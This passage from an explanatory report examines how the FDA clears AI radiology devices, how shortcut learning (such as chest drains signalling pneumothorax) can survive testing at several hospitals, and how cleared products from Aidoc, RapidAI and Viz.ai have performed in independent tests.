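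Youssef and colleagues looked for the reference standard, or ground truth, in the records of the 98 triage, detection and diagnosis products. For 56, they found no information on how the manufacturer had defined it. For another 27, the records mentioned expert judgement but not the experts' qualifications, and 7 products used biopsy. None of the records included the instructions given to the people who labelled the images. Without these, a radiologist cannot tell whether the labellers of chest X-rays treated a drain as proof of pneumothorax.

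Reporting has improved somewhat. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 on. In Salih's audit, the share of included reports with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on at least three of the audit's six principles did not change significantly.

### Trials of patient outcomes

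Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials of patient outcomes, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital, for three of 1,357 devices, a figure that attracted headlines. They argue that the aim of clinical AI is to improve health and that accuracy on stored images is only a substitute for that. In their own audit, Lin and colleagues found patient outcomes reported for three of 691 devices.

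An outcome trial measures whether patients do better when a hospital uses the software, and a device that relies on a shortcut could pass one. Suppose a triage device flags 95% of pneumothoraces already treated with a chest drain and 70% of untreated ones. At a hospital that used to read X-rays in order of arrival, the device would move most untreated patients up the list, so they would wait less and some might recover faster. The trial would correctly show a benefit, but nobody would have learned why the device missed 30% of untreated patients.

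Conversely, a device that has learned no shortcut might not change the number of deaths at a hospital where radiologists already read every urgent scan within minutes.

Outcome trials are also poorly suited to finding differences between subgroups. Deaths and readmissions are much rarer than findings on a scan, so a trial needs many patients to detect even an overall effect. Of the 34 registered trials in Abulibdeh's audit, 25 had no more than 500 participants, and only 9 reported any subgroup analysis. A retrospective test on a few hundred archived X-rays, grouped by whether the patient had a drain, would be cheaper and more likely to expose the shortcut.

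Prospective data offer one protection if a hospital enrols every eligible patient as they arrive. The test then contains the local mixture of treated and untreated disease, and the manufacturer cannot take sick patients from one place and healthy ones from another. A trial that measures only accuracy has the same protection, because it comes from how patients are enrolled.

### Poor disclosure or poor testing

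*Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a September 2025 preprint by Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, is the main reply to the audits. Diab and Lotter distinguish a test's rigour (how good the study was) from its transparency (how much of it the public can see). They argue that critics often infer a lack of rigour from what may only be a lack of transparency.

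Their case rests partly on the FDA's flexible framework, in which the standards for each kind of product have developed in practice and are not all written down. Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* quotes them on one of these standards. In their experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites that were not used to train the model, with patients who are demographically representative of those doctors will use it on.

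If they are right, manufacturers already have to do much of what the FDA's draft guidance recommends, even though the special controls for triage, detection and diagnosis software do not mention separate hospitals. Lin's audit found no site locations in 81.6% of the summaries, but that would then show only that manufacturers left them out.

Diab and Lotter place study designs on a "rigor spectrum", and the expected design depends on the product. The least rigorous design is nonclinical validation, such as a test on scans of a phantom, an artificial object with known dimensions. FDA guidance implies that this may sometimes be enough for software that takes measurements, but Diab and Lotter suspect that nearly all AI products of this type have been tested on patient data, whether or not the summary reports it. Retrospective tests on patient scans are more rigorous and are the norm for software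 that assists radiologists. Prospective studies are the most rigorous and have become standard in specialties other than radiology for devices that interpret medical images without a clinician.

By this measure, a triage product with a good retrospective test has met the expected standard, as have the 5% of radiology devices with prospective testing.

The audits support the argument that public clearance records omit some of what manufacturers tested. Youssef's team found no description of the reference standard for 56 products. The special controls require a standalone test for these types of software, and nobody can calculate sensitivity without a reference standard, so the manufacturers must have had one and omitted it. In Salih's audit, the share of reports with evidence on universality peaked at 45.5% in 2024 and then fell sharply. Manufacturers are unlikely to have suddenly stopped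 testing at several sites, so a change in what they reported is a better explanation.

Diab and Lotter warn against assuming that a test was not done because a summary does not report it, but even specialists make this assumption. Alshahrani cites Wu and colleagues for "the predominance of retrospective, single-site evaluations". Wu and colleagues found that 28% of summaries gave details of a multi-site evaluation, but this does not mean that the other 72% of devices were tested at only one site.

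Abulibdeh and colleagues partly agree. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes them as saying that the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". They add that clinicians cannot read what the FDA keeps private, which they call a separate problem.

The FDA's account of its own reviews gives Diab and Lotter some further support. The agency placed a hold on every 510(k) it later cleared under one product code, which shows that reviewers were examining the tests and asking for more. According to Carey, the agency's letter refusing the Harrison.ai petition also lists what needs fresh work for each new use, including how the manufacturer collects a representative dataset of suitable size and sets the reference standard. Someone who reads only the summary sees none of this exchange.

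The same letter limits the argument. If every one of these applications had deficient testing or results at first, the public should not assume that an undisclosed test was adequate just because a manufacturer ran it. The public also cannot tell how each company satisfied the reviewers. It might have tested a new set of scans, narrowed its claims, or just explained the original study better. The FDA's statement about the holds covers only one product code, and the agency made it while defending premarket review.

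The account of unwritten expectations comes from only two people with experience developing cleared products, and they present part of it as a suspicion. Outsiders cannot check when the FDA began to expect separate test sites or how consistently it has done so. Some summaries also did more than omit information. In Windecker's audit, 218 summaries (24.1%) explicitly stated that there had been no clinical performance study. Some of those devices may have been scanners or image-processing tools for which nonclinical testing was normal, and some manufacturers may not have counted a retrospective test on stored patient scans as a clinical study, but these explanations may not account for all 218.

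Three of Diab and Lotter's five recommendations would make testing stricter. They would end the option of purely nonclinical tests for AI measurement software, require reader studies for AI that removes noise from images or reconstructs them, and require prospective studies for software that interprets radiology images on its own. The other two recommendations are a mandatory checklist for the performance section of 510(k) summaries and a third-party database of performance validation.

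Their argument is stronger as a defence of the FDA than as reassurance about shortcuts in a particular product. It makes it plausible that many devices passed a test at new hospitals. But the expectations they describe concern sites and demographics, and neither they nor the FDA's letter, as Carey reports it, mentions routine tests for features such as drains or rulers. A checklist could show whether each product was tested for confounders if it required the manufacturer to enter the results or write "not tested".

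### Chains of predicates

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Youssef and colleagues traced these chains for their 98 products by following each predicate's submission number back to the first device.

All 25 products for diagnosis, or for detection and diagnosis combined, traced back to two De Novo devices: QuantX, which analyses breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, which finds bone fractures. One line from OsteoDetect led to Transpara, a breast cancer product, and from there to eight other breast products and one for prostate cancer. Another led through BoneView, a fracture detector, to Critical Care, which detects pneumothorax. EchoGo Pro, a descendant of QuantX, looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound, while its predicate looks for breast lesions on ultrasound.

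The 67 triage products all traced back to software from Viz.ai. Youssef's team reports no mismatch of function in this group, but only 31 of the 67 were for the brain, so the target disease must also have changed along these chains.

A predicate for another disease can offer very little help in finding a shortcut. The manufacturer of a fracture detector has no reason to test whether chest drains affect its results. Critical Care could match BoneView in intended use and technology, in the legal sense of those terms, without the comparison covering drains. The problem is greater when the first device in the chain did not use machine learning, which Lin and colleagues say is true of a third of AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Such a device cannot have learned a shortcut, so its testing would not have included a search for one.

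Old standards can also persist because the special controls that the FDA writes for a De Novo device apply to later products of the same type. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants on the FDA's list had created product codes under which the agency later cleared 181 devices. If the controls written for the first device omit earlier treatment as a confounder, they will also omit it for later devices unless the FDA revises them.

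Manufacturers that want to show equivalence also have a practical reason to model their study on the predicate's. If the earlier manufacturer reported one overall sensitivity with a confidence interval above 80%, the next can aim for the same result on a similar mixture of patients. When both sets of X-rays consist mostly of pneumothoraces with drains, two products with the same shortcut will look equivalent.

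The chain of predicates does not completely determine how a new device is tested. Each applicant still has to test its own software, and the FDA can ask for more than the predicate's manufacturer provided. In its letter on the petition, the agency stressed that finding two particular devices equivalent does not show that the same development process will suit the next one. Subgroup reporting has also risen since 2021, while nearly all devices were still going through the 510(k) route. Youssef and colleagues compared what the products were for, not how test protocols changed from one generation to the next, so their maps show how a weak test could be passed from one device to another but not how often that has happened.

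Updates make the record harder to follow. Alshahrani's 1,614 entries cover about 1,195 distinct devices, so roughly a quarter are further authorisations of a product already on the list. Lotter says in Carey's report on the rigour paper that transparency declines as manufacturers modify a device and file new 510(k)s. A hospital considering the latest version may therefore have to go back through several summaries to find the original test. The audits count each later summary as a separate device, so they probably understate what manufacturers have disclosed about a product over its history.

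## How can a model that relies on a shortcut pass a test at new hospitals?

The main safeguard in the FDA's draft guidance is a test at hospitals that supplied no training images. This test is good at catching a shortcut that exists at only one hospital, but it can completely miss one that comes from ordinary medical practice, such as the chest drain.

Suppose a model flags any X-ray with a chest drain and ignores everything else in the image. The manufacturer tests it on 2,000 X-rays.

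| | With a drain (flagged) | Without a drain (not flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| No pneumothorax | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flags 850 of the 1,000 pneumothoraces (85% sensitivity) and leaves 950 of the other 1,000 images unflagged (95% specificity), for an AUC of 0.90. These figures are respectable even though the model ignores the lungs. But it flags none of the 150 pneumothoraces without a drain, and those are the patients who most need the alert.

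The manufacturer then tests the model at a second hospital, where most archived X-rays of collapsed lungs were also taken after treatment began. If 85% of the pneumothorax images there show a drain, sensitivity is again 85%. If the share is 83% at a third hospital and 88% at a fourth, sensitivity is 83% and 88%, and the model seems to work at every hospital tested. Using ten times as many images would narrow the confidence intervals, but the estimates would be just as misleading.

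Testing a model at more hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the disease differs between them. In an emergency department that X-rays patients before treating them, perhaps 10% of the pneumothorax images would show a chest drain, so the sensitivity of a model that relies on drains would drop to about 10%. Testing at one such department would reveal more about the shortcut than testing on ten more archives of treated patients.

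Splitting the results by whether the image shows a drain would also have exposed the problem at the first hospital. Twenty pneumothoraces without drains would have been enough, because if a model flags 0 of 20, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 17%. Among the images without pneumothorax, the model wrongly flags all 50 that show a drain, so its specificity in that group is 0%.

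### Drains in research models

Real models rely only partly on drains, but the shortcut can still work at a new hospital. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained pneumothorax models on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. They tested the models on other CheXpert images and on the public dataset that Oakden-Rayner's team had used, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. In each test they compared 300 pneumothorax images with 300 that showed neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and they varied how many of the pneumothorax images showed a drain.

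| Pneumothorax images in the test | AUC at Stanford | AUC at NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

A developer who ran the mixed test at Stanford and then tested the models on NIH images in which every pneumothorax had a drain would have seen AUCs of 0.810 and 0.811, with no sign of trouble. Yet the AUC for untreated patients at NIH was 0.655. The close match between the first two figures is partly luck, since the NIH results varied by about 0.03 between training runs, but the gap between patients with and without drains is about five times that size. Accuracy also fell much more from Stanford to NIH for pneumothoraces without drains than for those with them. This would be expected if drains look much the same everywhere and what the models learned about the lung itself transferred less well.

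A more recent experiment compared two models at the same hospitals. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a clinician directs an AI coding agent to build a model. The clinician named chest drains as a likely shortcut, and the agent trained a pneumothorax model on the NIH images with several measures against it, such as balancing the share of drains between sick and healthy patients. On images without drains, this model had a higher AUC than one built without these measures, at 0.898 versus 0.701 at a hospital in Nagoya, Japan, and 0.963 versus 0.873 on VinDr-CXR, a public collection. Some of the gain may have come from general training techniques that the agent added at the same time, and another model supplied the drain labels. Still, improvements of this size suggest that relying on drains had greatly lowered the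 other model's accuracy at outside hospitals.

A model can detect pneumothorax without relying on chest tubes as a shortcut. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a pipeline that first locates the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. The paper reports comparable performance on x-rays with and without chest tubes.

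A small gap between the groups can also mislead, depending on how researchers calculate it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, and each group contained both sick and healthy patients. If everyone in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help the model rank one patient above another, so the AUC within the group reveals little about reliance on drains. The invented model would score 0.5 in both groups, with no gap. Sensitivity and specificity at the operating point would reveal the shortcut in either case.

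Pedersen and colleagues used an algorithm's drain labels for the NIH images without pneumothorax. When the team looked closely at five of these images, three had a drain that the algorithm had missed. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but mistakes like these make the test's comparison less reliable.

Some shortcuts other than drains would also work at a new hospital. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, mention models that use electrocardiogram cables as a sign of atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Hospitals everywhere use such cables. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that neural networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from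 front to back or back to front, even in images from a different collection. A COVID-19 model could therefore use either feature as a shortcut at a new hospital if it was linked to the disease there too. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee concluded that external validation alone may not be enough to detect a badly behaved model.

### Shortcuts tied to one hospital

External validation exposes a shortcut that depends on where the images came from. In the classic demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested research models on chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three US institutions. Based on radiology reports, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. The team trained one model on Mount Sinai images,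 one on NIH images and one on both.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the training source | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The combined model had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed images from Mount Sinai and NIH, but it did worse on images from Indiana. In the mixed set, recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues showed this by ranking the same images only by how common pneumonia was at each hospital, which gave an AUC of 0.861. When they tested the combined model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

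The model therefore did no worse at Indiana than at either training hospital. Its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly because the first score was inflated, not because Indiana was unusually difficult. A clearance summary that gave an AUC of 0.931 "across two sites" would have been accurate but almost useless to a third hospital.

The three hospitals differed in other ways, so the team ran a controlled version. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the two. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which strengthened the link between hospital and disease, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana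 had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap when the rates were uneven is too wide to be chance.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

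Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. The two areas used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). A model developed and used within a single hospital could therefore also learn a shortcut. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to associate portable scanners in general with pneumonia. Because hospitals usually keep portable scanners for patients too ill to move, such a model "may even generalize well", they write, but would have limited clinical use.

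In their 2021 audit of 130 devices, Wu and colleagues included a similar experiment on pneumothorax, which they also describe in a policy brief, *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They trained the same type of model separately on patients from NIH, Stanford Health Care and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, then tested each model at all three. Accuracy dropped substantially whenever a model was tested at a hospital other than the one where it was trained.

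The brief's only AUC figures compare white and Black patients. Among Beth Israel patients, the AUC gap between these groups was 0.024 for the model trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the two models trained elsewhere. All three models were tested on the same patients, so something about the training data, or how well it matched the Beth Israel patients, must have widened the gap.

Wu and colleagues attribute the variation between hospitals to patient demographics. They may be right, but their design does not establish this, because the hospitals may also have differed in scanners, labelling and how often the X-rays showed a drain. Results from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues for two of the same three institutions show how much drains alone can matter. The experiment by Wu and colleagues supports their recommendation to test at several hospitals, but it does not identify a shortcut.

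### Matching patients within one hospital system

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used data from a single hospital system and found that a model trained on that system's data depended on confounders. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. They also recorded details about each patient, such as age, sex, pain and a recent fall, and about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the request as urgent.

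Their fracture model had an AUC of 0.78. To find out what information the model was using, the team paired each of the 207 test images that showed fractures with a fracture-free image from a similar patient. After this matching, a recent fall or a particular scanner is about equally common in patients with and without fractures, so neither helps a model tell the two groups apart any longer. The team then repeated the test, matching on more variables each time.

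| How the team chose the fracture-free images | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is no better than guessing. Nearly all of the model's apparent ability to find fractures had come from image features associated with who the patient was and how the hospital had handled the case. Predictions from the hospital variables alone reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve them.

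Matching on age and sex barely changed the result, and these are the two characteristics manufacturers most often use to break down results in their public summaries. Such a summary could have shown good results for men, women, young and old even though this model relied on a shortcut.

Matching may make the test harder, because elderly patients who have fallen and whose doctors want an urgent X-ray may have other problems that resemble a fracture. But a model that had learned to detect fractures should still have done somewhat better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues also tested a model that another group had trained in Adelaide, Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, however, so its test was easier.

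Differences in training data and image processing may explain why one model depended on confounders and the other did not. The Adelaide group had about twice as many training images overall, and 12% of them showed fractures. Badgeley's team had only 572 training images with a fracture. The Adelaide system cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while Badgeley's team shrank the entire X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can blur a fine fracture line. Badgeley's team deliberately built a simple model because they wanted to compare many models rather than produce the best one. Their result shows that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 almost entirely through confounders, but it doesn't show that better-designed models usually do.

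This dependence also affects the doctor who uses the software. A radiologist who knows that the patient has just fallen may treat the model's high score as new evidence. If the model has picked up traces of the fall from the image, the radiologist counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both together.

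### What counts as proof of a shortcut

Studies of marketed devices report several kinds of results that suggest a shortcut, which can be ranked from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Rung | Finding | What it establishes | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The output changed when only the suspected feature changed | The model relies on the feature | Traces left by the editing |
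| Middle | Accuracy was lower in a subgroup defined by the suspected feature | Errors are associated with the feature | Case mix, label quality and sometimes the operating point |
| Bottom | Accuracy fell at a new hospital | A site effect | Case mix, prevalence, label quality or the operating point |

*Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. The researchers had to consider vaccination, age, sex, disease severity and the date of the images as possible reasons. A shortcut could have contributed, but so could a change in the disease or in the case mix, which means the kinds of patient in the test, such as how severe their disease is.

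How common a disease is, or its prevalence, mainly affects the share of alerts that are correct. For the combined pneumonia model, Zech and colleagues set the threshold to give a sensitivity of at least 95% in each test. On the mixed images from Mount Sinai and NIH, 28% of its alerts were correct, but at Indiana only 1.3% were. Specificity also fell, from 71% to 23%, but even at 71%, only about 3% of the alerts at Indiana would have been correct, because so few patients there had pneumonia.

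Label quality can raise or lower a model's test results. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports a pneumonia model whose AUCs were 5–11% higher on outside images than on images from its own source. The paper attributes the improvement to the labels, because the readers of the outside images agreed with each other more often. A hospital with less consistent labels could make a sound model look worse.

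The same alert threshold can also produce different error rates at different sites. Zhao and colleagues built another model to find air at the top of the lung. With one fixed threshold, it raised false alerts on 3.65% of normal lung tops in images from its own source, 2.59% in Aachen, Germany, and 1.71% in Nagoya. A buyer in Nagoya might see fewer false alerts but more missed disease.

Comparing patients with and without drains at one hospital removes many of the differences between hospitals. Prevalence does not directly affect this comparison if researchers use sensitivity and specificity, but it does if they use the share of alerts that are correct. Oakden-Rayner's team put that share at 90% for pneumothoraces with drains and 60% for those without. Part of that gap could arise without a shortcut, because cases with drains were four times as common in their test set.

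The remaining difficulty is that patients with and without drains also differ in other ways. Undrained pneumothoraces tend to be smaller, so the people labelling the images may also get them wrong more often. In a comparison between scanners, the operating point could also cause a difference, since one machine's images may all get slightly lower scores.

Matching and balancing strengthen subgroup evidence. Badgeley and colleagues balanced the variables they had on record, and Olesen and colleagues balanced the share of drains to explain a gap between men and women. Neither method can correct for unrecorded variables, such as the size of each pneumothorax.

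DeGrave and colleagues edited individual X-rays to change only the suspected feature, so the patient, the disease and the label stayed the same. Their COVID-19 models had lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. The team first checked some other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and the drop persisted when the team counted an outside image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They then swapped the markers showing the left or right side of the body between images of patients with and without the disease. The marker style more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them.

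Editing an image can leave traces, such as a visible edge, that the model might react to. As a control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect than swapping the markers. The models therefore relied on the markers. The experiment does not show what share of their errors the markers caused, or whether the models used other shortcuts that nobody thought to edit. A drain would be harder to test this way because it crosses the lung, so an editor would have to fill in the tissue behind it.

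Zech and colleagues made a comparable change to the training data, varying only how pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. This kind of experiment gives strong evidence about how a type of model learns, but it requires retraining, which an outside hospital cannot do with a product it has bought. To test the product by editing an image, the hospital only needs to be able to run the software on the altered copy and see the result.

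## How do cleared devices perform after clearance?

Once a product is on sale, a hospital can run it on its own archived scans and compare the results with the manufacturer's, without the FDA's files. Most products have had few such tests or none. When several hospitals have tested the same software, its sensitivity has sometimes differed among them by more than 20 percentage points.

### How many products have outside tests

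The most direct count of published evidence over time comes from Europe, where a medical device needs a CE mark to show that it meets European Union rules. Manufacturers must have clinical evidence to get the mark, but the evidence isn't public. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 CE-marked products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the count in a paper with the same main title. By March 2023 there were 173 products, and 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper.

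Of the 421 papers that Antonissen and colleagues added to the earlier collection, 45% were independent of the manufacturer, compared with 49% of the earlier papers, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 57% measured diagnostic accuracy, while others examined, for example, whether the software gives repeatable results. About 41% used data from more than one centre, and 34% used images from more than one make of scanner. The share of products with an independent test of accuracy is therefore at most 66%, and probably much lower.

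Of the 272 FDA-cleared devices that Lin and colleagues linked to published papers, 160 had only one or two papers and 24 had ten or more, counting papers by any author. Devices cleared from 2021 on were less likely to have any papers than those cleared earlier (32% compared with 44%), perhaps because researchers had had less time to test them. Registered trials are seldom independent. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. *FDA-Approved AI Solutions in Dental Imaging* (Shujaat, Aljadaan and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 cleared products from 13 companies and notes that several of the newer ones had no independent clinical validation.

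The largest collection of tests combines products sold in the United States or Europe. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) gathered 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. They found a single study for 135 products and ten or more for nine. Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, had the most, with 34. In 276 of the studies, the authors had no evident ties to the manufacturer. The review left out products without any study, so it can't show what share of the market outsiders have tested.

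Only 77 of the 545 studies gave both the number of patients and the product's performance by sex, age or race. Walston and colleagues found no significant link between this reporting and the authors' ties to the manufacturer.

They also calculated how low sensitivity in a subgroup can be for a given overall sensitivity. If overall sensitivity is *S* and the subgroup makes up a share *x* of the patients with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup is 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*, which occurs if every missed case falls in that subgroup. Lunit's product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average, so its sensitivity in women could in principle have been as low as 66%. If a pneumothorax device had an overall sensitivity of 90% and patients without drains made up a fifth of the cases, its sensitivity in those patients could be as low as 50%.

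### Fractures of the neck

The clearest drop in performance after clearance was in Aidoc's software for flagging fractures of the cervical spine (the neck) on CT scans. *CT Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Small, Osler and colleagues, 2021) reports results from both the product's original validation and the team's own. The original validation used about 8,000 scans, half of them with fractures, from 47 sites. Small's team ran the software on 665 scans from Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts and its affiliates, all taken before the hospital began using the product.

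Andrew Voter and colleagues published a second hospital test in 2021 (reported in AuntMinnie's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*). A third is in the abstracts of the American Roentgen Ray Society's annual meeting (ARRS, 2024).

| Test of Aidoc's neck fracture software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original validation, 47 sites | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| Small and colleagues | 76% | 97% |
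| Voter and colleagues | 54.9% | 94.1% |
| ARRS abstract | 83.3% | 98.9% |

Specificity held up fairly well, but sensitivity did not. Going by the published percentages, the software in Voter's test found about 67 of 122 fractures. The radiologists who originally read the Lahey scans found 93% of the fractures, so most of the ones the software missed were visible to a person.

Differences between the patients probably explain part of the gap. Small's team included only people who also had an MRI scan within 48 hours. Doctors at Lahey order one when they still suspect an injury after a clear CT scan, or when the CT scan shows damage that needs a closer look. The MRI scans also helped the team find subtle fractures in CT scans that might otherwise have counted as normal. The definition of a fracture also matters. Small and Voter counted old fractures, which the software was more likely to miss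 in Voter's test, while the ARRS abstract counted only acute ones.

Another part of the explanation is that the software is designed to look for a thin dark line through the bone, so it can overlook an injury in which the bones have moved apart or out of place. At Lahey it missed a dislocated fracture that was pressing on the spinal cord. This is a serious failure but not a shortcut, because the software was looking for a real sign of fracture that was absent in this case. Voter's team found that errors were associated with the patient's age and the type of fracture, but not with the scanner model or imaging location. That is evidence against a shortcut based on the scanner or location, but not against one based on a feature the team had no record of.

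The original figure is also somewhat doubtful. Its published 95% confidence interval is 95.7% to 95.9%, but with roughly 4,000 fractures in the test, the interval should be about 95.2% to 96.4%. Someone seems to have calculated or reported it wrongly, though this doesn't explain a drop of 20 points.

The software could not process 162 of the 869 scans that Small and colleagues first identified, nearly all because they came from other hospitals and lacked a usable file header. Those 162 included 35 with fractures. If those 35 count as misses, as in the FDA's suggested worst-case calculation, sensitivity at Lahey falls from 76% to 61%. The researchers expect fewer such failures in live use, when the company provides technical support.

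A later paper on a cleared device does not always provide new evidence. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* reports a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 91.9% for neck fractures in 328 patients, with scanners from five manufacturers. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Detects Cervical Spine Fractures from CT Scans*, which announced the 510(k) clearance of Avicenna.AI's CINA-CSpine, gives identical figures for the company's own test of the product. The two are probably the same test, so a buyer who read both could count the same evidence twice.

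### Bleeding in the brain

Hospitals have more often tested software for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Voter's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran Aidoc's product on scans from more than 3,600 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?*. The product caught a smaller share of haemorrhages than in earlier studies, and a smaller share of its alerts were correct.

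The group then looked for a cause. Health Imaging's *Algorithm's 'unexpected' weakness raises larger concerns about AI's potential in broader populations* reports that features of the bleed and a history of brain surgery were associated with worse performance. But measurements of image quality and texture did not explain the errors, and the researchers wrote that they were "unable to identify the source of this discrepancy". Even with full access to its own scans, the team could not say whether a shortcut was involved.

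Other tests cover products from Aidoc, RapidAI and Viz.ai. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* describes how Aidoc's product performed at a busy trauma centre. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Deep Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a review, lists a much larger test of the same product and a test of RapidAI's. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes two more tests of RapidAI's product, and *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* covers Viz.ai's. Aidoc itself publishes a comparison with Viz.ai at an academic medical centre.

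| Product | Setting | Scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | Trauma centre | 1,446 | 85.7% | 96.8% |
| Aidoc | Large retrospective test | 9,736 | 85.2% | 94.3% |
| Aidoc | Academic centre, on Aidoc's website | 1,192 | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Viz.ai | One institution | 4,203 | 85% | 98% |
| RapidAI | Several centres | 308 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| RapidAI | One local dataset | 881 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
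| RapidAI | One institution | 307 | 91.9% | 84.4% |

The last row shows that a product can seem much worse to its users than they would expect from its sensitivity. In the test at several centres, 96% of RapidAI's alerts were correct, compared with 45% at the single institution. Part of the drop occurred because bleeds were less common at the single institution, where they appeared in 12% of scans rather than about half. If the software had kept its earlier sensitivity and specificity, about 74% of its alerts there would have been correct. The remaining drop, from 74% to 45%, came mainly from lower specificity, which could be due to harder scans, a different scanner, a shortcut or an unsuitable operating point.

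Sensitivity also depends on the type of bleed. Viz.ai's product found 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 44% of those in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and it did better on larger and more recent bleeds. Two hospitals could therefore measure quite different sensitivities for the same software just because they treat different patients.

At the trauma centre, Aidoc's sensitivity was 90% for inpatients, 82% for emergency patients and 54% for outpatients, though the outpatient figure is very rough because only 13 outpatients had a bleed. The pattern resembles the one for drained and undrained pneumothorax, in that the software did best on patients already in hospital. But inpatients may have had larger bleeds, and a breakdown by department can't show whether the difference comes from that or from the software relying on a tube or a surgical scar.

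The 99.2% on Aidoc's website comes from a test that compared two products and left out follow-up scans. Radiologists settled the true diagnosis where the products disagreed, so a bleed that both missed could have gone uncounted, which would raise the measured sensitivity of both.

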